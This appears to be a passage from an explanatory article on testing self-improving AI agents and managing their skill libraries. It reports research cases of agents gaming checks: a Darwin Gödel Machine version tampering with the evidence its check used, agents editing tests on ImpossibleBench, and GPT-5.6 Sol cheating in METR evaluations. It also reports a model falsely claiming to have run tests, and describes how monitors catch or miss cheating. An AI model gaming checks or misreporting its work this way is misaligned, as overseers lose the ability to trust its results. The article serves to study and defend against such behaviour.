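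The control, run with GPT-5.3-Codex in law, finance and healthcare, suggests that the skills weren't responsible for most of the gain:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Every task from scratch | 0.466 |
| Earlier tasks and feedback, no skills | 0.605 |
| Earlier tasks and feedback, with skills | 0.602 |

The middle row shows that the skills don't account for the whole improvement. They helped on some tasks with exact requirements. In healthcare, the score on tasks checked by a program rose from 0.25 with history alone to 0.50 with skills. But history alone did better than skills on open-ended answers in all three domains, perhaps because skills made the agent follow earlier grading criteria too closely.

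The experiment leaves out agents that have the skills but not the history. Saved skills are usually used by such agents, because the next user starts a new session. Skills that add nothing for an agent with the full history could still help an agent without it. Guan and colleagues could test this by giving the finished library and new tasks to agents that have no history.

### Whether the right procedure reaches the agent

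A skill may fail to help with a new task because the task has nothing in common with the earlier ones. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by choosing test tasks that each share at least one reusable procedure with a training task but are different problems. The procedures come from agents' runs and include ways to search or to verify a result. The benchmark has 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks, covering web research, algorithms, software repair and professional knowledge work.

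They compared three automatic methods. Memento retrieves the most similar past case, ReasoningBank retrieves written strategies, and GEPA improves one prompt that the agent uses for every task. A reference condition, Anchor, supplies skills drawn from the training tasks and uses the benchmark's own labels to choose the right ones for each test task. These labels wouldn't exist in deployment. Each model ran in two harnesses, with three runs per task:

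| Average score (%) | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier experience | 37.5 | 49.2 | 36.7 |
| Memento | 35.1 | 50.7 | 36.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 41.1 | 51.6 | 37.1 |
| GEPA | 38.7 | 52.7 | 42.4 |
| Anchor | 45.0 | 59.7 | 42.5 |

Anchor raised the score in all 24 combinations of model, harness and domain, even though its skills came from other models' runs. Procedures can therefore transfer between models if each agent gets a suitable one. The automatic methods had to find good content and match it to the task, and each lowered the score in at least four combinations.

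Most of those losses were small. The scores have standard errors of around five points, so even a method that helped slightly everywhere would probably show a few losses among 24 results. Memento's largest loss, from 45.8% to 9.5% on software repair with Qwen3.5-27B in one of the harnesses, is too big to explain that way. Gao and colleagues suggest that Memento retrieved cases that superficially resembled the task but needed a different solution.

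The gains are specific to this test set. By design, every test task has a relevant training task, and the sampling favours tasks of moderate difficulty. A company's real work would include some tasks where nothing in the library is useful.

### Finding a skill among thousands

An agent in use may also have to find the right skill in a large collection. To measure the cost of this step, *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* gathered 34,198 public skills and tested three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks, with three runs per task. Conditions ranged from skills the agent had to load to no skills at all. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

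| Skills available | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Curated, with an instruction to load them | 55.4 |
| Curated, agent decides | 51.2 |
| Curated plus irrelevant ones | 43.5 |
| Search of the collection, curated skills included | 40.1 |
| Search of the collection, curated skills removed | 38.4 |
| None | 35.4 |

The curated skills add 20 points when the agent is required to load them, but less than five when it must find them among other skills. When Claude had to find them, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and irrelevant skills reduced that to 31%. Kimi K2.5 loaded skills more often, but telling it to load them barely changed its pass rate, so an agent can evidently load a skill without using it well.

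With the curated skills removed, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B scored slightly below their results with no skills, while Claude still gained three points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks without curated skills, Claude searched the collection and rewrote the skills it found to suit each task, and its pass rate rose from 57.7% to 65.5%. A general skill that doesn't fit a task may therefore still be useful as a draft.

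A test that gives the agent the right skill for a new task measures the skill's content. To predict results in use, the evaluator also needs to test the agent with the full library and no hint about which skill to open.

### A test procedure

Anyone building or judging such a system can start by dividing the available tasks into three sets. The agent writes, revises and selects its artifacts using only the first, the development set. The second contains new inputs for the same capabilities, and the third contains different tasks that should benefit from those capabilities. Tasks that share a client, template or source document belong in the same set, because otherwise the agent may have already seen most of an answer. For monthly expense reports, the development set could cover January to June, the new-input set could cover July to December, and the new-task set could contain invoice checks.

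New inputs should vary the details an artifact might have hard-coded, such as file names, column order, currencies and the number of rows. Before opening the two test sets, the evaluator freezes the library and fixes the interface of any tool that a program will test directly. If the results lead to a revision, the old test sets become development data, and the next test requires new sets.

Every condition should use the same tasks, model, harness and step limit. The choice of tasks can easily outweigh the effect of a skill. In *SkillEvolBench*, the average score on new tasks varied by 42.1 points between environments but by only 5.4 between conditions. Each run should be a fresh run. Besides the condition with the new skill and the full library, four others are useful:

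| Condition | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| No skill | Whether the skill helps at all |
| Summaries of earlier runs | Whether turning those runs into a skill added anything |
| The new skill, with an instruction to load it | Whether failures come from its content or from agents not opening it |
| A curated skill, if one exists | How much room for improvement remains |

An evaluator can judge one finished skill by repeating the tasks with the same files. An evaluator who is judging a method of writing skills also has to repeat the whole writing process, because the next attempt may produce a much better or worse skill.

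For a comparison with and without a skill on *n* tasks, with *k* runs per task in each condition, the standard error of the average difference is approximately

√((*σ*² + 2*v*/*k*)/*n*),

where *σ* is how much the skill's true effect varies between tasks and *v* is the average variance of a single pass/fail result when the same task is repeated. Suppose *σ* is 0.2 and *v* is 0.1, which would fit a set where agents almost always pass or fail most tasks. With three runs per task, the 95% margin is about 14 points for 20 tasks and 6 points for 100 tasks. For a fixed number of runs, spreading them over more tasks gives a smaller margin, but some repeats are still necessary to see which tasks have unstable results. Three runs per task and condition is a reasonable minimum. A company with only 20 old reports can detect a skill that raises the pass rate from 30% to 60%, but it can't tell whether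 a smaller change of five points is real.

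## When the check is satisfied and the task is not done

Testing on new inputs reveals little if the check that grades the results shares the agent's mistake, or if the agent has interfered with the check. In a *shared error*, the author and the tester misread the task in the same way, but in good faith. In *gaming*, the agent makes the check report success without doing the task. Both produce false passes, but they leave different traces and need different remedies.

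| Where to look | Shared error | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the run | The agent does the work and the tests run normally | The agent edits tests or works on the grader instead of the task |
| Scores over time | High from an early stage | Often a sudden jump with no matching improvement in the results |
| Results with trusted grades | Wrong in the same way each time | Wrong wherever the check wasn't looking |

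Honest revision can also overfit an artifact to narrow tests, but that requires neither a misreading nor any interference.

### One misreading in both places

Suppose a company asks an agent to convert the dates on its suppliers' invoices to year-month-day form. The instruction gives 03/04/2026 as an example but doesn't say which number is the month. The suppliers are British, so it means 3 April. The agent assumes that the month comes first and writes a parser that returns 2026-03-04. It then writes three tests: 03/04/2026 should give 2026-03-04, 12/25/2026 should give 2026-12-25, and 13/45/2026 should cause an error. All three pass, and more tests based on the same assumption wouldn't reveal the mistake.

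Real invoices would probably expose the mistake. Of the 365 dates in a year, 221 have a day above 12, and the parser would reject them because there is no 13th month. It would silently misread another 132 and get the remaining 12 right because the day and month are the same number. With five random dates, there is a 99% chance that at least one causes an error. But some date libraries try the other order when the first one fails. A parser using one of these would misread the same 132 dates and never report an error. To catch the mistake, the agent would need a date whose meaning it can confirm, such as one from an invoice that also spells out the month.

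*A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) describes a case in which a model was asked to check whether two words have "the same characters", and its code also compared how often each character occurred. When the wording was changed to the "same set of unique characters", the model's new code passed every test.

If the tester has already seen the faulty code, it is even less likely to notice the mistake. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using five models and three sets of Python problems. They collected programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, then had the same model write tests for them. A fault counted as caught only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests from a new session that had only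 the task description caught 25%. The new session did better for all five models, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

More careful prompting didn't close the gap. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to question and correct its own tests produced 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the plain task description, but they caught fewer faults. Adding the task description to a prompt that already contained the code raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, so the models apparently relied on the code and made little use of the description. In many cases, the tests written from the description alone triggered the faults less frequently than the other tests did, so the other tests seem to have run the faulty code but accepted its wrong output as correct.

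Isolating the tester takes little effort and clearly helps, but the isolated sessions still missed three quarters of the faults. The faults were hard to catch because, for each task, Konstantinou and colleagues chose the program that failed the fewest trusted tests. They also used the same model to write and test the programs, so their experiment doesn't show whether a different tester would catch more.

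Having a different model write the tests may not help if that model also reads the code. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that tests written from incorrect code were more likely to accept it. Its results also suggest that models are misled less by their own faulty code than by code from elsewhere, so whether the tester sees the code may matter more than which model it is.

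Sometimes nobody has kept the original instruction, as may happen with an old tool in a library. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) proposes having a model describe the intended behaviour from the code and then write tests from that description alone. If the code has a bug, the description can still present it as intended behaviour. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) argues that writing a correct specification still requires a human.

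### Whether a different model would notice

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would have given 33%. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

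Choosing a tester from another company reduces this overlap only a little. After adjustment for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second, where a shared base architecture added another 8 points. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing both author and tester with better models may leave fewer errors but cause the tester to miss a larger share of them.

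A second model is still useful. When both models were wrong, their answers differed 40% of the time on the first leaderboard and 58% on the second. Disagreement shows that something needs checking, though not which answer is right. A second model helps less with a date format, which has only two likely readings, because two models that both get it wrong will agree.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap on legal questions, where models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

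Some of this agreement may reflect errors in the answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. In some of these cases, the question or its key turned out to be flawed. If several models agree with each other but not with a trusted grade, someone should check the grade too.

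Shared errors also affect model judges. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, so the judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones, sometimes marking their correct answers wrong. They recommend using questions with known answers to measure the judge's error separately for each pair of judge and model. An audit of a checker's work on one agent may therefore not apply after the developer switches the agent to a new model.

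### When the writer and the tester settle on easy tests

If one model learns to write both programs and tests, easy tests may bring it the highest reward. Suppose it gets 1 point when its program passes its test, loses 0.3 for a test too weak to find faults, and gains 0.5 for a test that exposes one. If the program is faulty but passes a trivial test, the model gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 for a test that catches the fault. Training will favour the trivial test, and the pass rate can rise while the programs remain faulty.

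A model that is rewarded when its code passes its own tests can learn to write trivial tests. *Code-A1* (2026) calls this self-collusion. One way to prevent it is to have the model write tests from the problem description alone, but these tests tend to be generic and miss faults specific to one program. *Code-A1* instead trains two models, rewarding one for writing programs that pass and the other for writing valid tests that expose faults in them. The test writer can read the code because it gets no reward for letting a faulty program pass.

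Trusted tests, like those used to compute CURE's reward, can also prevent this drift. Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding tests only for accepting every correct program would encourage tests that accept nearly anything.

The same drift could happen without training if an agent revises both a skill and its tests over several rounds. To detect it, a developer can keep a few results known to be wrong and run every new version of the tests on them. If later versions reject fewer of these results, the tests are getting easier to pass.

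### Changing what the check sees

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It scores each new version on coding tasks and archives those that can still edit code. Any archived version can be the starting point for another change. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%.

When the record of its earlier actions grew very long, the model behind the agent sometimes claimed to have run a set of tests and passed them all, though it had run none. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a hallucination, and nothing they report suggests that the model meant to deceive. But a loop that relies on the agent's own account of its tests would accept the work whether the false claim was a mistake or a lie. The program that controls the agent should therefore run the tests and record the results itself.

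They then asked the system to fix this fault and scored each new version from 0 to 2 on three tasks. One version reached 1.67 by reducing the false reports. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by interfering with the evidence the check depended on, despite an instruction not to. It hadn't solved the problem. This happened even though the checking code was hidden from the agent while it made its changes, and such gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. The archive kept a history of every change, so the researchers could see what had produced the perfect score.

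This was a separate experiment, and it doesn't imply that the main gains came from gaming. The best version developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a different set of coding tasks, where the original agent scored 14.2%.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents exploit flawed tests by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions. Agents were instructed to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so any pass meant that the agent had broken the instructions. With one altered expected value per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench but 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are shorter and self-contained. With an added test that contradicted an existing one, it passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks.

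These rates come from tasks that an honest agent can't pass, which are rare in ordinary work. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where agents can also succeed honestly, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks with hidden grading, found attempted exploits in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) across 14 models. Eight of those trials earned some reward, but no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Argon had the highest rate, 5.3%, and ranked in the middle of the models tested, so the problem isn't confined to the weakest agents.

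### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

Even a few gamed runs can matter if they happen on the tasks that determine the result. METR, which evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It classed a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

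| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, though they come from the same runs. The interval in the middle row is enormous because discarding the gamed runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos on the standard rule. The two lower estimates depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, since any case it missed counts as a success.

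An evaluator testing a skill has to choose how to count gamed passes, in which an agent satisfies the check without doing the task. Suppose agents using the skill attempt 20 tasks, with ten honest passes, six honest failures and four gamed passes. The pass rate is 50% if the gamed passes count as failures, 62.5% if the evaluator discards them and 70% if they count as successes. To decide whether to keep the skill, the evaluator should count them as failures, because the user didn't get the finished work. But this may understate what the agents can do, since they might have solved some of those tasks honestly, so a report should give the number of gamed passes along with the score.

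### What reduces gaming

Zhong and colleagues tested several remedies on their impossible tasks. These are the results for GPT-5 on tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | Rate before (%) | Rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, LiveCodeBench | 92 | 1 |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | 66 | 54 |
| Option to stop and ask for human help, SWE-bench | 54 | 9 |

Instructions alone nearly eliminated the problem on short tasks but made little difference on larger ones. The option to stop worked better on SWE-bench. It also reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Adding the option caused only a small loss on normal tasks. An agent with this option could report an ambiguous date format instead of guessing.

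Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the normal tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests preserved more of their honest performance. This helped most with models that cheated mainly by editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but it didn't stop other kinds of gaming. An agent that writes its own tests can work under the same restriction if the controlling program saves a copy outside the agent's reach and runs only that copy. Locking the tests doesn't fix errors that they share with the agent's solution, such as a misreading of the task.

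Repeated submissions had the opposite effect. On average across all the models, they raised the honest pass rate from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

A model that reads the record of each run can catch some of the remaining cheating. In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the monitor passed code that contradicted the task after the agent gave a plausible excuse for it. *OWE-Bench* also used models to read every trial, and people checked each finding that it counted. This removes false accusations but doesn't recover missed cases. If the models missed the same share of cases as the monitors did on SWE-bench, the true rate of attempts would be about 2% to 3% instead of 1.3%.

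### Trusted grades and human review

Occasional trusted grading can expose both shared errors and gaming, because the evidence comes from outside the loop. In the date example, one invoice with a known date could be enough. The agent shouldn't know which results will be graded, and the grader should work from the finished output, not the agent's report.

Human reviewers should likewise work out the right result from the original request before they read the agent's tests, or they may adopt the same misreading. A reviewer who only checks that the code agrees with its tests will approve the wrong date, even though anyone who knows that the suppliers are British would spot it.

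The number of passing results a reviewer needs to check depends on how many are wrong. If 5% are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1.3% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 230. For rare problems, it is more practical to have a model read every run and people check the ones it flags. People should also check a small random sample of the runs it didn't flag, to find out what the model misses.

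## Deciding what enters the library and what is removed

A faulty artifact in the library can do more damage than a faulty result that gets past a reviewer, because it can spoil every later task that uses it. Suppose an agent's receipt reader drops the minus sign on refunds, and the agent later writes scripts for monthly totals, tax and budget forecasts that all call the reader. When a forecast looks wrong six months later, the agent will probably examine the forecast script first. The session in which it wrote the reader is over, and nothing in the reader's file shows that the agent tested it only on months without refunds.

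Small error rates also add up when tools depend on each other. If a task passes through five tools, each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

For a chain of five tools to be right 90% of the time, each tool would have to be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent. Errors that fall on the same difficult inputs do less damage. If all five tools failed on the same 10% of inputs, the chain would still be right 90% of the time. But a chain can also fail when each tool works as its author intended. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) classifies the faults behind 1,059 repairs to an agent's skills. About 17% were mismatches between skills, such as a return value that the calling skill didn't expect.

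### Admission

The simplest admission test is to repeat the task with the new artifact, but an agent can pass that test without using the artifact. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a system called Agent Skill Induction. Its agent works on websites and turns successful runs into Python functions. For example, it might replace a click on "Marketing" and another on "All Reviews" with `open_marketing_reviews()`. A language model judges which runs succeeded because there is no trusted grader.

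Before storing a function, the system rewrites the record of the run to call the function in place of the separate clicks. It then deletes any ordinary actions after the last function call and replays the shortened record, and the agent has to finish the task from there. In one run, the last action was to tell the user that the answer was 2. Keeping that action would have made the replay give the right answer even if the new function had opened the wrong page. A function enters the library only if the judge accepts the result, the run called the function, and every call to a new function changed the page.

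Functions passed this test in 15.6% of turns. An earlier method, which stores text instructions without such a test, added instructions in 31.4% of turns. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 32.7% of tasks with no library, 36.3% with the text instructions and 40.4% with the functions. The 23.5% gain in the paper's abstract is the relative increase from 32.7% to 40.4%.

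Wang and colleagues converted the tested functions back into text to separate the effect of testing from the effect of using code. On the shopping site, the agent completed 39.0% of tasks with this text, compared with 32.6% with untested text. Their main results list 34.8% for what appears to be the same untested condition, so testing may have added four to six points. The same model did the tasks, wrote the functions and judged the replays, so it could admit a function based on its own misreading. A replay also provides little evidence that a function will work on new inputs, and nearly all the tools in EvolveTool-Bench failed on those.

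Other systems have stricter admission tests. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) runs a skill on made-up data to check that it handles every argument and file type it is supposed to support. *Selm* (2026) tests the library as a whole and keeps a change only if the agent scores better with the new library than with the old one on a separate set of tasks. This can catch a skill that works but distracts the agent from a better one.

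*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives a reason to test skills in combination too. Of 72 skills, 70 would have passed if tested individually, but every pair interfered when a model had to apply both in one call. These skills were part of the model's weights, so the result doesn't show that skills stored as files would interfere as often.

### Keeping the evidence

An admission test is more useful later if the agent keeps a record of it. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (Huang and Huang, 2025) proposes storing an "evidence bundle" with each skill, containing the inputs and outputs of the test runs, the results of each check, and the version of the verifier that ran them. Anyone can then repeat the tests, for example after a switch to a new model. The bundle also includes hashes, so a later change to the skill or its evidence will show up as a mismatch.

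This protection works only if the agent can't rewrite the bundle and its hashes together, so Huang and Huang assume that the agent has no write access to the verifier or the evidence. They published a small demonstration, which turns a successful tool call into a reusable program, tests it on held-out tasks of the same kind and saves the results. They also describe an evaluation plan but report no measurements, so it's still unknown how much these records would improve a library. The records must also be protected, because test runs on real receipts or medical files contain private data.

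A useful record for the receipt reader would list the months the agent tested, the number of revisions before the first pass, and the other scripts that call the reader. It should also link each finished expense report to the version that produced it. Then, if someone finds the refund bug, the company can work out which reports to redo.

### Re-running old tasks and rolling back

Each change to an artifact can break something that used to work. Shi and colleagues tested for this with an agent that plays Minecraft and keeps its skills in a network, where each can call others. Whenever the agent mastered a new task, they had it repeat the ones it had mastered before. It mostly still succeeded, while Voyager's success on old tasks fell quickly as it learned new ones.

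Their system, Programmatic Skill Networks, also changes reliable skills less often. Each skill has a value *V*, which is its success rate minus an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as the skill gets more use. When a task fails, the chance that the system edits a skill involved in the failure is

*P* = 0.9 · *σ*(5(0.6 − *V*)) + 0.1, where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

A new skill starts at *V* = 0, where the chance of an edit is 96%. The chance falls to 55% at *V* = 0.6 and 21% at *V* = 1. Without this "maturity gate", failures in later tasks kept causing edits to skills that already worked, and the agent's overall success rate was lower. The gate depends on an accurate success rate, which is easy to get in Minecraft because the character either has the item or doesn't. In an office, a lenient check could give a faulty skill a perfect record, and the gate would then make the fault less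 likely to be fixed.

The system also reorganises its code, for example by moving a routine that several skills share into a skill of its own. It proposed 139 reorganisations, and automatic checks rejected 43 of them before any code changed. After applying a proposal, the system looks at three recent tasks that use the affected skills and undoes the change if the success rate has dropped by more than 20%. It rolled back four times in 131 iterations with GPT-5-mini and 12 times in 180 with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a weaker model. Only seven of these 16 rollbacks followed a drop in performance, and the rest followed errors in the reorganisation itself.

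Three tasks are too few to show that the remaining changes were harmless. If a change lowers a skill's success rate from 100% to 80%, all three tasks will still pass 51% of the time. A safer rule is to keep a fixed set of old tasks for each artifact and, after a change, run the sets for that artifact and everything that calls it. *SkillOps* (2026) describes a program that traces risk along these dependencies. It completes a full maintenance pass over 2,000 skills in less than a second on an ordinary processor, with almost no calls to a language model. Finding out what to retest therefore takes little compute, although running the tests may take much more.

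An artifact can also stop working without being edited. Zhou and colleagues point out in their survey of agent skills that a stale dependency can break a useful skill. In the web experiments, a function for sorting products worked on a site with a drop-down menu but not on Target's site, which opens a sidebar instead. Old tasks therefore need to be re-run on a schedule as well as after edits.

Rolling back gets harder once other artifacts depend on the new version. Suppose version 2 of the receipt reader returns amounts in pence instead of pounds, and the agent then writes a tax script that expects pence. Restoring version 1 would make every tax figure wrong by a factor of 100. A version history should record which versions worked together, so the agent can restore them as a set.

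### Merging and removing

Agents often write skills that duplicate ones they already have. In 60 of the 139 proposals, Shi and colleagues' system had found a skill that duplicated an existing one, and in another 48 it had found skills that shared a routine. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that near-duplicates also divide the evidence, leaving too little about each skill. An agent that has used each of three similar receipt readers four times can't tell much about any of them, but it would learn more from using one reader twelve times.

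Merging skills has its own risk, because a bug in the merged version affects everything that called the originals. Shi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 tidy Voyager's 58 skills in a single pass. The library grew to 65, because the model added seven general skills and kept most of the old ones or turned them into short wrappers. An agent with this library succeeded on 69% of a series of tasks, compared with 85% for their own system, which reorganises its skills as it learns. They conclude that tidying works best alongside learning. But the comparison leaves out Voyager's original library, so it doesn't show whether tidying helped or hurt.

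Some evidence suggests that upkeep as a whole is worthwhile. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) lists "maintenance-off collapse" among the failures that deployment and benchmark papers report, and warns that finding the right skill in an unstructured library can get harder as the library grows. But the benefit of upkeep is hard to measure because benchmarks often report only an agent's final performance and not how its library changed.

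The simplest removal rule is to delete unused tools, as TroVE does, but this keeps faulty tools that are used often. Deleting a tool or skill after its first failure would be too strict, because a skill that works 90% of the time would have a 41% chance of being deleted within five uses. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* therefore protects new skills until they have a minimum amount of evidence. After that, it permanently bans harmful skills, but a skill removed because the model no longer needs it can return if the model starts failing without it.

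*Selm* moves weak skills to a "graveyard" and doesn't let them back in under the same identity. An agent could still write the same faulty skill again under a new name, so it should also keep the test that exposed the fault.

*Beyond Gain* (2026) shows why removing a skill can be a mistake even when agents score the same with and without it. Equal scores may mean that the model has learned to do the job alone, or that the test tasks never covered what the skill is for. For example, a skill for handling refunds will make no difference in months without refunds. Before that skill is removed, the agent should attempt some refunds without it to see whether it is still needed.

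### Testing for safety separately

A tool can pass every test of usefulness and still be dangerous. For example, a tool might unpack archives into the right folder but not check the file paths inside them. An attacker could then supply an archive that overwrites files elsewhere on the computer. Using the tool on ordinary archives won't expose this flaw, even after a thousand successes.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how often agents create this kind of problem for themselves. They wrote 25 test cases, each based on a different type of security weakness. The agent first did a harmless task, during which it could write and save a tool, and then a similar task where security mattered, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious path.

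Averaged over eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In 34.5% of cases, the saved tool was insecure. In another 31%, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, so scanning new tools at admission would have missed nearly half the problems. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details from customer data. When the agent reused it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

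The exact percentages are uncertain because each of the 25 cases counts for four percentage points, and because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also the model that got the best score. The main results don't include agents that wrote their code from scratch each time, so they don't show how much of the risk came from saving and reusing tools. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

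Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would turn outside code into tools without noticing that it was malicious. They hid harmful code in eight popular GitHub projects, which gave 371 samples. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of them. When told to assess the project's safety first, that model refused 69.0%. To judge whether such an instruction is practical, a developer would also need to know how many harmless projects it makes the agent refuse. For self-made tools, Shao and colleagues recommend scanning each tool automatically before it enters the library and having a model check it again whenever an agent reuses it in a new setting. They haven't tested this proposal, but the second check at least addresses the cases where a secure tool was used unsafely.

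*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) argues that dangerous tools will tend to stay in a library if they are useful. It calls this a "capability ratchet" and describes it as irreversible. The first claim is convincing for any library that keeps tools only for their usefulness, because that rule gives no grounds for removing a dangerous tool that works. "Irreversible" is too strong, though, since someone who finds the tool can delete it.

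The paper's experimental evidence concerns deliberate attacks. In Hermes, an open-source framework for self-modifying agents, all 40 malicious payloads persisted, and the security scanner blocked only one. It isn't clear how the blocked payload persisted. The experiment shows that harmful content can survive in one framework, but it doesn't test whether dangerous tools stay in a library because they are useful.

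Tools that are safe individually may also be dangerous together. One tool might read payroll files and another might email attachments, and both could pass a safety test, but an agent with both could email everyone's salary to a supplier. This risk is inferred from how the tools work, not measured. The cases in which agents misused a secure tool are related evidence, but they don't show how often safe tools combine to do harm. A safety test should cover what an agent can do with the whole library, including any private data it can read and any way it can send data out.

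### Changes that need human approval

A person can't review every edit, and for most edits there's no need. If an agent rewords an instruction, the old tasks still pass and the change is easy to undo, automatic checks are enough. Some changes need approval even when all the tests pass:

| Change | Why tests aren't enough |
|---|---|
| An artifact gains the ability to pay, send, publish or delete | A rollback restores the code but can't recall a payment or an email |
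| An artifact needs new permissions, private data or outside code | A test can show that the access works, but not whether the company should allow it |
| The agent wants to change its tests, admission rules or rollback program | A weaker check could approve every later fault |
| Many other artifacts depend on the one that will change | One missed fault would affect all of them |

Changes to the agent's own program or the model's weights also deserve more caution than changes to a single skill. Zhou and colleagues explain in their survey of coding agents that these deeper changes affect more decisions and are harder to trace or reverse.

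The reviewer should see what changed since the last approved version, what the artifact can access, what depends on it, and its test results. The approval should cover only the version reviewed. If the controlling program stores that version's hash and checks it before each use, any later edit by the agent will cancel the approval until someone reviews the new version.
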